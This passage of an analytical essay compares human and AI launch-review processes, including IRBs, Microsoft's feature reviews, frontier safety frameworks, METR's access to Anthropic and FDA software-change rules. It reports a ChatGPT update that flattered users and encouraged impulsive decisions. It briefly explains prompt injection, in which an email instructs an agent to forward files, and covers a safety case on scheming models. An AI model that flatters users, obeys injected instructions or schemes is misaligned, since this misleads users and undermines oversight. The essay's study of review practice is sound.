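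A company could easily test its own panel for fatigue by shuffling the agenda and recording how many questions reviewers ask about each feature. The shuffling is necessary because, if the chair always puts the riskiest features first, reviewers will ask fewer questions by the end of the afternoon even if nobody is tired. The parole study had the same problem.

The previous case matters as well as the time of day. For each additional violation an inspector had cited at one business, the inspector cited about 1.5 percent more violations at the next. Ibanez and Toffel cite other researchers who found the reverse among judges, loan reviewers and baseball umpires, who were more likely to accept a case just after rejecting one. It is therefore hard to predict whether a feature benefits or suffers from being reviewed after a bad one, but a random order at least keeps a team from always being reviewed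 after the same other team.

### Looking for something rare

People also miss things because they have stopped expecting to find them. In a 2005 laboratory study, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner suggested that people searching an image miss more targets when targets are rare. This would be worrying in airport security or cancer screening, where most bags and scans contain nothing dangerous.

Experts show this effect too. In *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe showed the same breast cancers to specialists in two settings. The specialists missed 30 percent of them in ordinary clinical work, where cancers are rare, and 12 percent in a test where cancers were common. The images were no harder to read in the clinic, so the most likely explanation is that the specialists expected to find fewer cancers there.

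Rarer targets may be even harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Some of that gap may exist because players had hardly ever seen the rarest items and didn't know what they looked like. A safety reviewer would have the same difficulty with a new kind of harm.

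Reading a proposal differs from searching a picture because a reviewer can ask the applicant a question, and the danger may lie in something the document leaves out. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many harmful proposals a committee misses. But the same problem probably affects proposal review, since a reviewer who expects a harmless proposal has less reason to look up the drug or open the link to the earlier approval.

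Tiers make this problem worse for light-tier reviewers and better for the full panel. In the invented example of 1,000 past proposals, human sorters put five of the ten harmful ones among 900 light cases and the other five among 100 full reviews. Sorting therefore changes the rate of harmful proposals from one in 100 overall to one in 180 in the light tier and one in 20 in full review. Better sorting makes harmful proposals rarer still in the light tier, which gives its reviewers less reason to stay alert for the few that remain.

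Seeded cases are a possible remedy, because they make problems less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had people look among many Ls for a letter T that was usually absent. When the experimenters added trials they knew contained a T, and told people afterwards how they had done, people missed fewer of the rare Ts.

When people had to look for both a T and an O, the added trials helped mainly with whichever letter appeared in them more often. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people's attention went more readily to shapes that looked like the letter they had been finding, not because they inspected more of the display.

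If this applies to safety reviews, a company that seeds its queue only with privacy leaks will get reviewers who are good at spotting them but may be no better at noticing that the email assistant can write to strangers. The seeded cases would have to cover the harms the company fears and change as those harms change. They also take up reviewers' time. If one case in 20 is fake, a panel that can review 100 features a month will review only 95 real ones.

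Haste may also cause some of the errors in these searches. In one experiment, people given the chance to correct their last answer caught their own mistakes, which suggests that they had seen the target but answered too quickly. A panel could copy this by recording its decisions in the afternoon and letting members reopen any of them the next morning.

### Asking people to approve what an AI does

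Agentic features often leave review to the user. The software shows a permission prompt before it sends a message or deletes a file, and waits for the user to click. The user is then the only reviewer, has no training in reviewing, and wants to get on with something else.

If the email assistant asked before sending each message, its user would answer about 1,800 prompts a year at the rates assumed earlier, and only one prompt in a million would matter. A screening specialist finds cancer in perhaps one examination in 100 or 200, and still misses some cancers. The user is unlikely to read every prompt carefully for even a month.

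A company can't tell whether people are paying attention from the share of prompts they accept. If 999 requests in 1,000 are harmless, a perfectly careful user accepts 99.9 percent of them, and a user who clicks without reading accepts 100 percent. The two users differ in how often they refuse a harmful request. A company could measure this by showing volunteers planted harmful requests, such as a draft reply with the wrong client's invoice attached, and blocking the message if they approve it.

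Asking less often should help. Suppose the assistant asks only before writing to somebody new, which happens once in 50 messages, and all the damaging messages fall in that group. The user would then see a prompt about every ten days, and one prompt in 20,000 would involve a damaging message, compared with one in a million before. The user would probably be less irritated too. Damaging messages would still be far rarer than the rarest items in the airport game, so the company shouldn't rely on the prompt as its main protection. A one-minute delay before sending, with a cancel button, would also let the user correct a hasty click.

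Programmers who review AI-written code have a different problem, the volume of code. Suppose a programmer writes 150 lines a day and a colleague checks them in half an hour. If the programmer starts using an AI agent and submits 1,500 lines a day, checking them at the same pace takes five hours. The colleague will probably read faster instead, which puts them in much the same position as a newly promoted patent examiner.

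AI-generated code may also need more checking than before. Someone who wrote 150 lines by hand has read them at least once, but someone who submits 1,500 AI-generated lines may not have. A second AI system can read all of them without slowing down, but it may miss the same problems as the first, and its approval gives human reviewers another reason to expect that nothing is wrong. If AI increases submissions tenfold, reviewers of features and code alike will have to choose between working as quickly as before and working as thoroughly.

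### The cost of sending everything to full review

One response to all these weaknesses is to send every proposal to the full panel instead of relying on light review. Applicants would then wait longer, though how much longer depends on the institution.

At ten large Veterans Affairs IRBs, 277 sampled studies took an average of 112 days to get through review. After adjusting for differences between the boards, expedited reviews were 44 days shorter than full ones. If the type of review caused that whole gap, moving 100 expedited studies to full review would add about 4,400 days of waiting in total. The gap was much smaller at an academic medical institution described in *Characteristics and Causes for Non-Accrued Clinical Research*, where expedited reviews took 51 days on average and full reviews took 60.

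These gaps only roughly estimate how much longer an easy study would take if it went to the full committee. Studies that go there are usually more complicated, so part of the difference would remain whoever reviewed them, and 44 days is probably too high. But moving every easy study to the full committee would also lengthen the queue for the hard ones, and today's review times don't include that added delay.

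Committees do not cause all the delays. At one Veterans Affairs medical centre, researchers' slow replies to requested changes accounted for 80 percent of the extreme delays. Exempt studies at the ten boards took about as long as full reviews because a separate research committee also had to look at them. Similarly, a ten-minute safety check would save a company little time if features still had to wait three weeks for legal review.

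Full review can be quick when the institution treats it as urgent. During the Ebola epidemic, the World Health Organization's ethics committee took an average of 18.8 working days from a complete submission to final approval by the full committee, and 14 for expedited review, according to *Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies*. The full committee gave its first decision in about seven working days. This suggests that a company could fully review one dangerous feature quickly, but a committee with hundreds of features to review can't treat all of them as urgent.

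Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what the review adds. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, define burden as cost that gives participants no extra protection. They collected 52 studies and found enough evidence to conclude that this burden exists. For example, IRBs sometimes asked for different and even competing changes to the same study. But the evidence was too limited to estimate the size of the burden or to serve as a basis for reforming the rules.

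They made one exception, for research at several sites, where review by each local IRB is likely to be burdensome. The nearest equivalent in a company is a feature that goes separately to the privacy, security and legal teams, each of which asks for its own description of it. Letting those teams share one file and one meeting would save time without making any team's review less thorough.

### Limiting what comes in

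An organisation that can't add reviewers and doesn't want to review less carefully can still reduce the number of submissions. Otherwise the backlog grows. If teams submit 110 features a month and the panel can review 100, 120 features will be waiting after a year, and a new one will wait more than a month for its review to start.

arXiv, the website where many scientists post papers before journals publish them, took this approach in October 2026. Volunteer moderators check submissions before they appear. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that the site received 40,363 submissions that September, against 20,569 two years earlier, and that they led to almost 9,000 support tickets. AI tools had made papers much quicker to produce. Each person may now submit two papers a month and have no more than three in progress at once. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap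 while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

One argument for the limit is fairness between authors. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) of 404 Media that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Good papers could wait days or weeks as a result. A limit on each person mostly affects those who submit the most, while a general slowdown would affect everyone.

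arXiv had already tried narrower measures. According to Gault, it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work. Moderators could also limit individual authors at their own discretion. That worked while only a few people wrote unusually fast, but it meant that somebody had to notice each of them.

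The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. It also does not cap the total, since 25,000 people could each submit two papers and together exceed September's figure.

Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle of the limit, which counts rejected papers towards the two allowed. Avasthi argues that the amount of science on the site now depends on how much time volunteers have, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. AI tools can legitimately make a good researcher faster, and the limit treats that researcher like somebody who floods the site with filler. This is a fair criticism of a permanent limit, but a temporary one is easier to defend. Without it, the moderators' time would still limit what appeared, and the authors who submitted the most would take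 up the largest share of that time.

The objection matters less inside a company, which can hire reviewers and tell its teams which features to build first. But a limit on submissions would tempt teams to bundle unrelated changes, which is mostly not a problem for arXiv. A team with two slots a month and ten changes to launch could put all ten in one submission. arXiv might welcome bundling, since it complains about authors who split one study into several thin papers. For a safety panel it would be dangerous, because reviewers could overlook a serious change, such as letting the email assistant send messages, when it is listed among minor ones like a new font or a shorter summary.

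Counting rejected proposals would also discourage teams from submitting doubtful ones, which the panel most needs to see. A company would do better to limit how many features a team can launch each month, but not how many reviews it can request. Teams would then have a reason to drop their weakest ideas before review. They would have a reason to hide a risky change inside a larger one only if each submission counted as a single launch.

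## How AI companies review launches now

Large AI companies check launches at two levels. In a model review, staff test whether a new AI model has dangerous abilities, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. In a feature review, they consider how one product built on a model could affect its users and other people. The email assistant needs both, but the best-known company policies cover only models.

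### Microsoft's feature reviews

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft's teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release, or about ten every working day, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

The employee who submits a case answers a few factual questions, and software assigns the requirements that match the answers. Employees are still classifying their own cases, but factual questions make this safer because wishful thinking is less likely to affect the answer to "Can it send messages?" than the answer to "Is it low risk?" Microsoft added quality checks on this sorting during the year, but its account of the change doesn't include how often the checks altered a result.

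Some cases go to a heavier tier called Sensitive Uses. A product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare might
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict human rights, as cameras with image recognition might if they deterred people from gathering in public

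Teams must notify Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI about these uses, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission. The office also keeps and periodically updates a list of "restricted uses". Microsoft therefore combines a predefined list with case-by-case judgement, much as American ethics committees do.

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team received more than 450 cases in the year to June 2026, nearly double its average of roughly 240 a year in earlier years. It has received about 1,900 since 2019. Microsoft doesn't say how many people review these cases, so it's unclear whether each one now gets less time. Nearly 30 percent of the cases were custom systems for particular customers, and more than 30 percent involved agents or other autonomous features.

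It is also unclear whether the 450 cases are part of the 2,500. The share of submissions that reached the upper tier of review is 18 percent if they all are, and about 15 percent if none are. Either share suggests that Microsoft doesn't reserve that tier for a few extreme products.

Microsoft is less clear about who can refuse a launch. Its Office of Responsible AI guides product teams, and a council led by its president, Brad Smith, and chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, meets every quarter to oversee the programme. But Microsoft's description of its release reviews doesn't identify who has the power to refuse, or who decides when a product team disagrees with a reviewer. Under the American research rule, by contrast, a university's officials can't approve a study that the ethics committee has not approved.

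### A published review of an email agent

One of Microsoft's case studies covers Copilot Cowork, an agent that closely resembles the self-sending email assistant. It can send emails with attachments, schedule meetings and manage calendars for office workers. Microsoft gave it a Sensitive Uses review.

The reviewers worked with the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. They were concerned about harmful content, inaccurate work, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user writes prompts that get the model to break its safety rules. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an incoming email with instructions to forward the user's files.

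Microsoft responded with several safeguards. Cowork can access only what its user can access, and it labels its output so that recipients know an AI helped write it. It must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June.

That exception could cover many actions. Somebody who types "reply to everyone who asked about the invoice" may have approved forty emails without seeing any of them. Microsoft's choice is defensible, because the alternative is forty prompts, which the user would probably stop reading. Whether it is safe depends on how often Cowork misunderstands an instruction. Microsoft reports that tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the risks, but it gives no figures and doesn't say what it compared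 Cowork with.

Microsoft says Cowork qualified for the review because of its agentic capabilities, but none of the three published criteria mentions agents. An email can get somebody fired, so a reviewer could fit Cowork under "life opportunities". A product team in a hurry could just as easily conclude that an office tool affects nobody's legal status, safety or rights. If Microsoft in practice sends every agent of this kind to the upper tier, a separate criterion for tools that take actions on a user's behalf would make that clearer.

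Microsoft also describes a fault that outside researchers found after a release. Attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the main audit log, which customers use to see who opened what. The company searched more than 90 million entries in a separate set of logs, found no evidence that the fault had harmed customers, and fixed it. Testing the underlying model for dangerous abilities would not have revealed the fault, because it lay in the connection between the product and the log.

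### How companies sort models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a frontier safety framework, a policy for handling catastrophic risks from their most capable models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with new laws in California and the European Union. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind has applied its policy, the Frontier Safety Framework.

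| Company | What triggers a review | How the company sorts models | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A new frontier model, or a material change in the risk from an existing one | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by a Safety Advisory Group (Preparedness Framework, 2025 version) |
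| Anthropic | A public model significantly more capable than those already analysed; also a report on all public models every three to six months | Four thresholds: known chemical or biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI, and automated research | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | Testing at regular intervals | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | A company governance body, for models that reach a level (2025 version) |

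The tiers describe what a model can do. For cyberattacks, a model in OpenAI's lowest tier might help an attacker about as much as public sources do. A model in the highest tier could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI has no settled tiers for harmful manipulation, such as election interference. It thinks monitoring after release may deal with that risk better than testing before release.

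OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. The 2018 change to the American research rule set the opposite default, under which a reviewer who can't decide about a listed study may leave it in the lighter tier. The cautious default makes more sense for a model that might help spread a disease than for a study that takes a small blood sample. OpenAI also commits not to deploy a model while the remaining risk is too high.

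Anthropic's commitment to pause has become more conditional. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised in the first version of its policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. It still commits to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

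The argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway could be correct, but any company could use it to justify almost any launch. Anthropic's policy includes a partial check on this. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on this argument, the board and the trust must approve the report too.

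A company can also pause a release when no rule requires it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on developers being "willing (or required)" to withhold it if they see signs of trouble. Anthropic's policy relies largely on willingness, since outside the situations it lists, the company would "strongly consider" a pause but doesn't promise one. That leaves much of the decision to senior leaders, who can usually resume a release as freely as they paused it.

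### What a model review leaves out

Suppose the company behind the email assistant buys access to a model from one of these developers. The developer has tested the model and found that it falls below the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The email company then lets the assistant send messages by itself. The model's capabilities have not changed, so repeating the developer's tests would produce the same results.

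The harm would also be a poor fit for a frontier framework because it is spread over many small incidents. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. At the rates assumed earlier, the assistant sends about 50 damaging messages a day. If each costs somebody $2,000, the total is about $36 million a year, so the damage would take 27 years to reach $1 billion.

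OpenAI would reassess a model if building it into OpenAI's own systems materially increased the risk of severe harm. That condition wouldn't cover an ordinary email product made by someone else. Anthropic says that its policy covers only catastrophic risks, and that the company addresses other concerns through its usage policy and research on AI's effects on society.

These limits are reasonable. A process for preventing pandemics would work badly if staff also had to use it to check every email product. But the email company might treat the developer's review as a substitute for its own. If asked about the safety of a feature, its staff could reply that it is "built on a model that passed safety testing". That is true of the model, and a tired reviewer could easily accept it as an answer about the feature.

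Many businesses get their models through a cloud provider, which can add to the confusion by doing its own review. Microsoft reports in *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) that it reviewed every flagship model it added to its Azure OpenAI Service. By the time the assistant launches, two companies may have approved the model without either knowing that the assistant will write to strangers.

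The email company should review what it has added: permission to send email, access to an address book, and the user's ability to intervene. It can rely on the developer's tests to determine whether the model could help build a weapon, since it probably couldn't determine that itself.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Model changes unrelated to weapons or cyberattacks can also cause harm. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it sometimes validated their doubts, fuelled their anger or encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

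OpenAI published two accounts of its sycophantic GPT-4o update. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained how the update had got through review.

OpenAI had run automated tests of the model's abilities and safety, and the results generally looked good. It had also compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the update with those of people using the old version, and the users with the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test that specifically measured sycophancy, so it had to weigh a vague objection against encouraging numbers. It went ahead with the update and later called this the wrong decision.

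The user trial was particularly poor protection because people tend to like being agreed with, so a trial that measures whether users like a model will favour one that flatters them. Trying a change on a few people first is normally sensible, but it works only if the company measures something that gets worse when the harm occurs. The makers of the email assistant could make a similar mistake by counting how many users keep automatic sending switched on, because a user who never learns that the assistant has offended a client will keep it on.

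This was mainly a failure of the review process. Experts had examined the update and noticed a problem, but the company approved it anyway. More reviewers would have helped only if their doubts could have delayed the launch.

OpenAI changed that part of the process. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as grounds for blocking one. It also promised to block launches based on testers' impressions, even when quantitative results looked good. That promise will be hard to keep, because an executive under pressure to launch will find a tester's unease easier to dismiss than a failed test.

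The promise is hard for outsiders to check. The framework OpenAI published a year later doesn't list sycophancy among the risks it covers. The nearest category, harmful manipulation, is mainly about coordinated campaigns to sway the public. OpenAI may well have kept the promise through other internal procedures, since it wrote the framework for legal purposes and never meant it to cover everything.

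### How outsiders rate the frameworks

The most detailed ratings come from Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

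A company can score low against nuclear power standards without being reckless. AI risk management is young, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural at this stage. They scored companies' documents rather than their practices, so a company with careful staff and a vague document would score badly. The ratings predate Anthropic's rewritten policy and OpenAI's new framework.

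A fairer comparison is between the companies themselves. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The best governance practices together would have scored 75 percent, but the median company scored 20 percent. Scientific uncertainty is a weak excuse for this gap, because a company can write down who has the power to stop a launch without any new research. Stelling and colleagues found that it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

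Most of the companies also scored close to zero for commitments to look for unknown risks. They focused on risks defined in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Sycophancy would have been easy to miss under that approach.

### What reviewers found in a Google DeepMind safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers then spent about a day a week for three months examining it, and had little contact with the company.

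The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for publishing its safety case and the tests behind it. But they couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide whether to launch Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research.

They also couldn't tell whether the argument covered the model alone or the model together with its memory, its tools and the software that lets it act. The difference is crucial for an agent, because a model that could otherwise only write text might be able to delete a customer database if it had the password.

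The reviewers' most useful objection was that severe harm can happen by accident. Google DeepMind had argued that an AI would need great skill at concealment to cause such harm, because ordinary oversight stops those that lack it. The reviewers cited two accidents in response. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

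In both cases, someone had the access needed to make a change, and the normal checks failed to catch the mistake. Nobody was concealing anything. The examples suggest that a company should worry about what a feature has permission to change even if it is confident that the model has no hidden goals. They don't prove that Gemini was dangerous, and the safety case was about deliberate scheming, not accidents.

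### Evaluators inside the building

The Gemini reviewers had to work mostly from published documents. Anthropic has since given some outsiders much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, would get access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive information.

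The first results showed the value of this arrangement and its main weakness. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers move faster.

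METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That is much better than a silent omission, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement because they can't see the evidence needed to check it. METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts would want to see it.

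Under its framework, OpenAI may ask independent evaluators to help assess a model's risks or test its safeguards, but it doesn't have to.

Outside assessors can check whether a company follows its own policy, which is a compliance review, or judge whether the policy is good enough, which is an adequacy review. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how compliance reviews could work. In the minimal version, a company could hire an accounting firm, let it read the company's governance documents, and announce that a review had taken place. In the most thorough version, technical experts would also examine the company's systems, and the company would delay some launches until it had fixed important failures.

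Anthropic now commits to an outside compliance review about once a year. Such a review might find problems like those Anthropic reported in 2024 after checking its own compliance. It had finished one round of model tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. The delay breached Anthropic's policy but was probably harmless. The missing techniques were more serious because they could have made a model look less capable than it was, though Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

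This scrutiny reveals little about the email assistant's risks, because the METR assessment covered AI research and the frameworks cover catastrophes. A company could hire an assessor to check whom the assistant can write to, but these evaluators have not yet reported doing that kind of work.

### Stanford's committee for harms to society

Stanford University has tried an Ethics and Society Review that, unlike an ordinary ethics committee, covers risks to people outside the study, such as discrimination against a minority group or misuse of a new technique.

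Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe the first year of an ethics review process in *Ethics and society review*. Researchers applying to a large AI funding programme had to explain how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. A panel from several disciplines read these statements and could ask for changes. The researchers couldn't receive their grants until they had completed the process.

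The panel reviewed 41 proposals. It most often raised harms to minority groups, the need to include more of the affected people in the research, possible misuse, and data that didn't represent everyone. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58 percent said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

These results are encouraging but limited. Researchers may have been polite about a panel that controlled their access to funding, and a change to a project's design doesn't necessarily prevent harm. The survey also can't show what would have happened without the panel. It does give some support to the idea that review works partly by making applicants think.

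The timing of Stanford's review may be the most useful part for a company. The panel saw projects before the work began, when researchers could still easily change their plans. If a similar panel asked the email team in its first week how the assistant might harm the people who receive its messages, the team could design it to write only to existing contacts. If the panel asked two days before launch, the team would have a strong incentive to argue that the problem was minor.

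A company would have to adapt Stanford's process, because the panel reviewed 41 proposals in a year and Microsoft receives that many feature submissions in about four working days. A similar panel could consider a new kind of agent, but not every change to an existing agent.

### The numbers companies keep to themselves

Readers can use Microsoft's two totals to estimate what share of its cases reach the upper tier, but not how many launches the reviewers delayed or stopped. Microsoft's account of its release reviews describes several products that were released with added safeguards, but none that stayed unreleased. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks don't require either company to publish how many launches it blocks.

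The yearly total that Meta gives for its partly automated reviews reveals how busy the process is, but not whether it changes anything.

To judge how well a company's review works, an outsider would need to know how many features the company changed, delayed and withdrew, as well as how many it refused. Suppose two companies each review 450 risky features in a year. One refuses 20. The other refuses none, but its reviewers persuade 60 teams to remove a dangerous permission and another 15 to withdraw their features. The second company's review is probably more effective, but it would look weaker to an outsider who saw only the number of refusals.

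The light tier matters even more because most features go through it. A company could report how many light-tier cases its reviewers moved to a heavier tier, and how many later caused an incident. Without those figures, outsiders can't distinguish a light tier that contains only harmless features from one that nobody checks.

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. An account of a blocked launch could reveal product plans or a weakness that attackers could use. A yearly total of blocked launches for each tier would reveal neither. The total might embarrass a company that had never blocked a launch, and it might discourage reviewers from refusing one if executives thought a high number looked bad. Also publishing the number of features changed during review would reduce that pressure, because a company could then take credit for problems its reviewers fixed.

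## When a change to an approved feature needs a new review

Most software launches change something that reviewers have already approved, so somebody has to decide each time whether the earlier approval still covers the product. A significant change is one large enough to require a new review. If a company counts too few changes as significant, an approval ends up covering a very different product from the one reviewed, but counting too many makes reviewers spend their time on trivial changes such as new fonts.

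Researchers face this question less often than AI developers do, because a study eventually ends. An email assistant that changes every week for ten years will go through more than 500 versions.

### How ethics committees handle changes

When a researcher asks to change an approved study, the federal rule lets a single reviewer approve "minor changes" through expedited review, even if the full committee approved the original. Larger changes go back to the full committee. The rule doesn't define "minor", so each IRB has to decide which changes between an extra reminder call and a higher dose count as minor.

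IRBs depend on researchers to report changes to their studies. The Hopkins researchers failed to report that they had changed how they prepared hexamethonium. The inspector general described similar lapses in 1998, after examining trials of four experimental medical devices. Researchers had implanted one device in three times as many people as the IRB had approved. Others had started work without making the required changes to the consent form, or had continued for six weeks after the IRB suspended the study.

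Yearly re-review gave IRBs another chance to notice such problems, but boards often hurried through it and relied mostly on paperwork. Officials at the six centres that the inspector general visited said they had seldom been to a research site in the past year. An IRB might therefore learn about the extra implants only if the researcher's own summary mentioned them.

The 2018 requirements ended yearly re-review for most studies that qualify for expedited review. They also ended it for full-committee studies in which only data analysis or follow-up through ordinary medical care remains. An IRB can still require yearly re-review but has to record why. According to Brown University's *Expedited Review*, staff there instead check whether a study is still running and remind the researchers to report changes and problems. Brown kept yearly review for FDA-regulated studies.

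The case for dropping re-review is that a perfunctory check takes time and gives false reassurance. The studies pose little risk, and researchers must still ask the IRB before changing them. A yearly check is also slow, because an unreported change made at a random point in the year would go six months on average before the IRB had a chance to find it.

The argument for a yearly review is that it took place whether or not a researcher recognised that something had changed. Some important changes happen outside the study, such as a new paper showing that a procedure is more dangerous than anyone thought. The inspector general wanted IRBs to do more checking of approved research, but groups representing IRB professionals and medical colleges feared this would damage researchers' trust.

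Dropping re-review seems reasonable for an anonymous survey, which will probably change little in a year. It is a poor precedent for software, because a feature that was low risk when reviewers approved it may gain several new abilities in that time.

### The test for medical device software

Medical devices are a closer match, because their makers also update software that people are already using. A manufacturer that sells a device through the lighter 510(k) route must make a new submission if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". It must also do so for a major change in the device's intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) acknowledges that the agency and manufacturers sometimes interpret "major" and "significant" differently, and sets out how to decide. In outline, the manufacturer does the following:

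1. It asks why it is making the change. If it intends to significantly improve patients' results or reduce a known risk, it probably needs a new submission.
2. It sets aside changes that only strengthen cybersecurity, or only return the device to the specifications FDA last cleared.
3. It asks whether the change could create or alter a hazardous situation, or require a new safeguard against serious harm.
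4. It asks whether the change could significantly affect how well the device does its medical job.
5. It looks for unintended effects. For example, a new operating system might disrupt the code that runs the device's parts.
6. It compares the changed device with the version FDA last cleared.

The exceptions and the questions about hazards and performance come from descriptions of the 2016 draft of the guidance by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, and MPO, a trade magazine. The comparison with the last cleared version comes from FDA training slides, in which the agency also tells manufacturers to assess simultaneous changes both separately and together.

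If a change requires a new submission, the manufacturer can't sell the changed device until FDA clears it. If it doesn't, the manufacturer must still document the change and show its records to an FDA investigator on request. The guidance isn't binding, but FDA still listed it as final in June 2026.

Even an attempt to make a device safer triggers a review. A manufacturer that expects a change to affect safety has already accepted that the change matters, and attempts at improvement can fail. Suppose the email team adds an automatic check on recipients and, trusting the check, removes the user's confirmation prompt. The team could honestly call this a safety improvement, but a reviewer should still look at it.

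FDA also treats a design change the same way whether engineers call it a "bug fix", a "patch" or a "tweak". The same rule would help in a company where teams have learned which words get a launch through review quickly.

The main weakness is that manufacturers apply the test to their own products, and their records help only if somebody reads them.

### Approving changes in advance

A device that uses AI may need frequent retraining, and a new submission each time would be slow. FDA therefore allows a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan, which covers a range of future changes. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should have three parts:

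- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them
- an assessment of their effects

FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes, using the agreed methods, without a new submission for each. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that plans are available under the more demanding premarket approval route as well as the 510(k) route. *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* (Jha) says that a plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a submission, and that FDA must still review changes outside it.

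The email company could write a similar plan for replacing the assistant's underlying model. The plan might allow a replacement if the new model sends nothing to the wrong person in 30,000 test messages. That result would mean the true error rate is probably below one in 10,000 (the 95 percent confidence limit). At 50 million messages a day, that could still mean 5,000 misdirected messages daily, so the plan would also need to require a small first release.

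It helps to agree on the test in advance, when nobody has a launch date to protect. But a plan can cover only the harms that the people writing it have thought of. OpenAI's launch tests for its sycophantic GPT-4o update didn't measure sycophancy, and the update would have passed any plan that also left it out.

### What the law counts as a change

Four sets of European and British rules tie a new assessment to a change in a product or model:

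| Rules | What triggers an assessment | What the company does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
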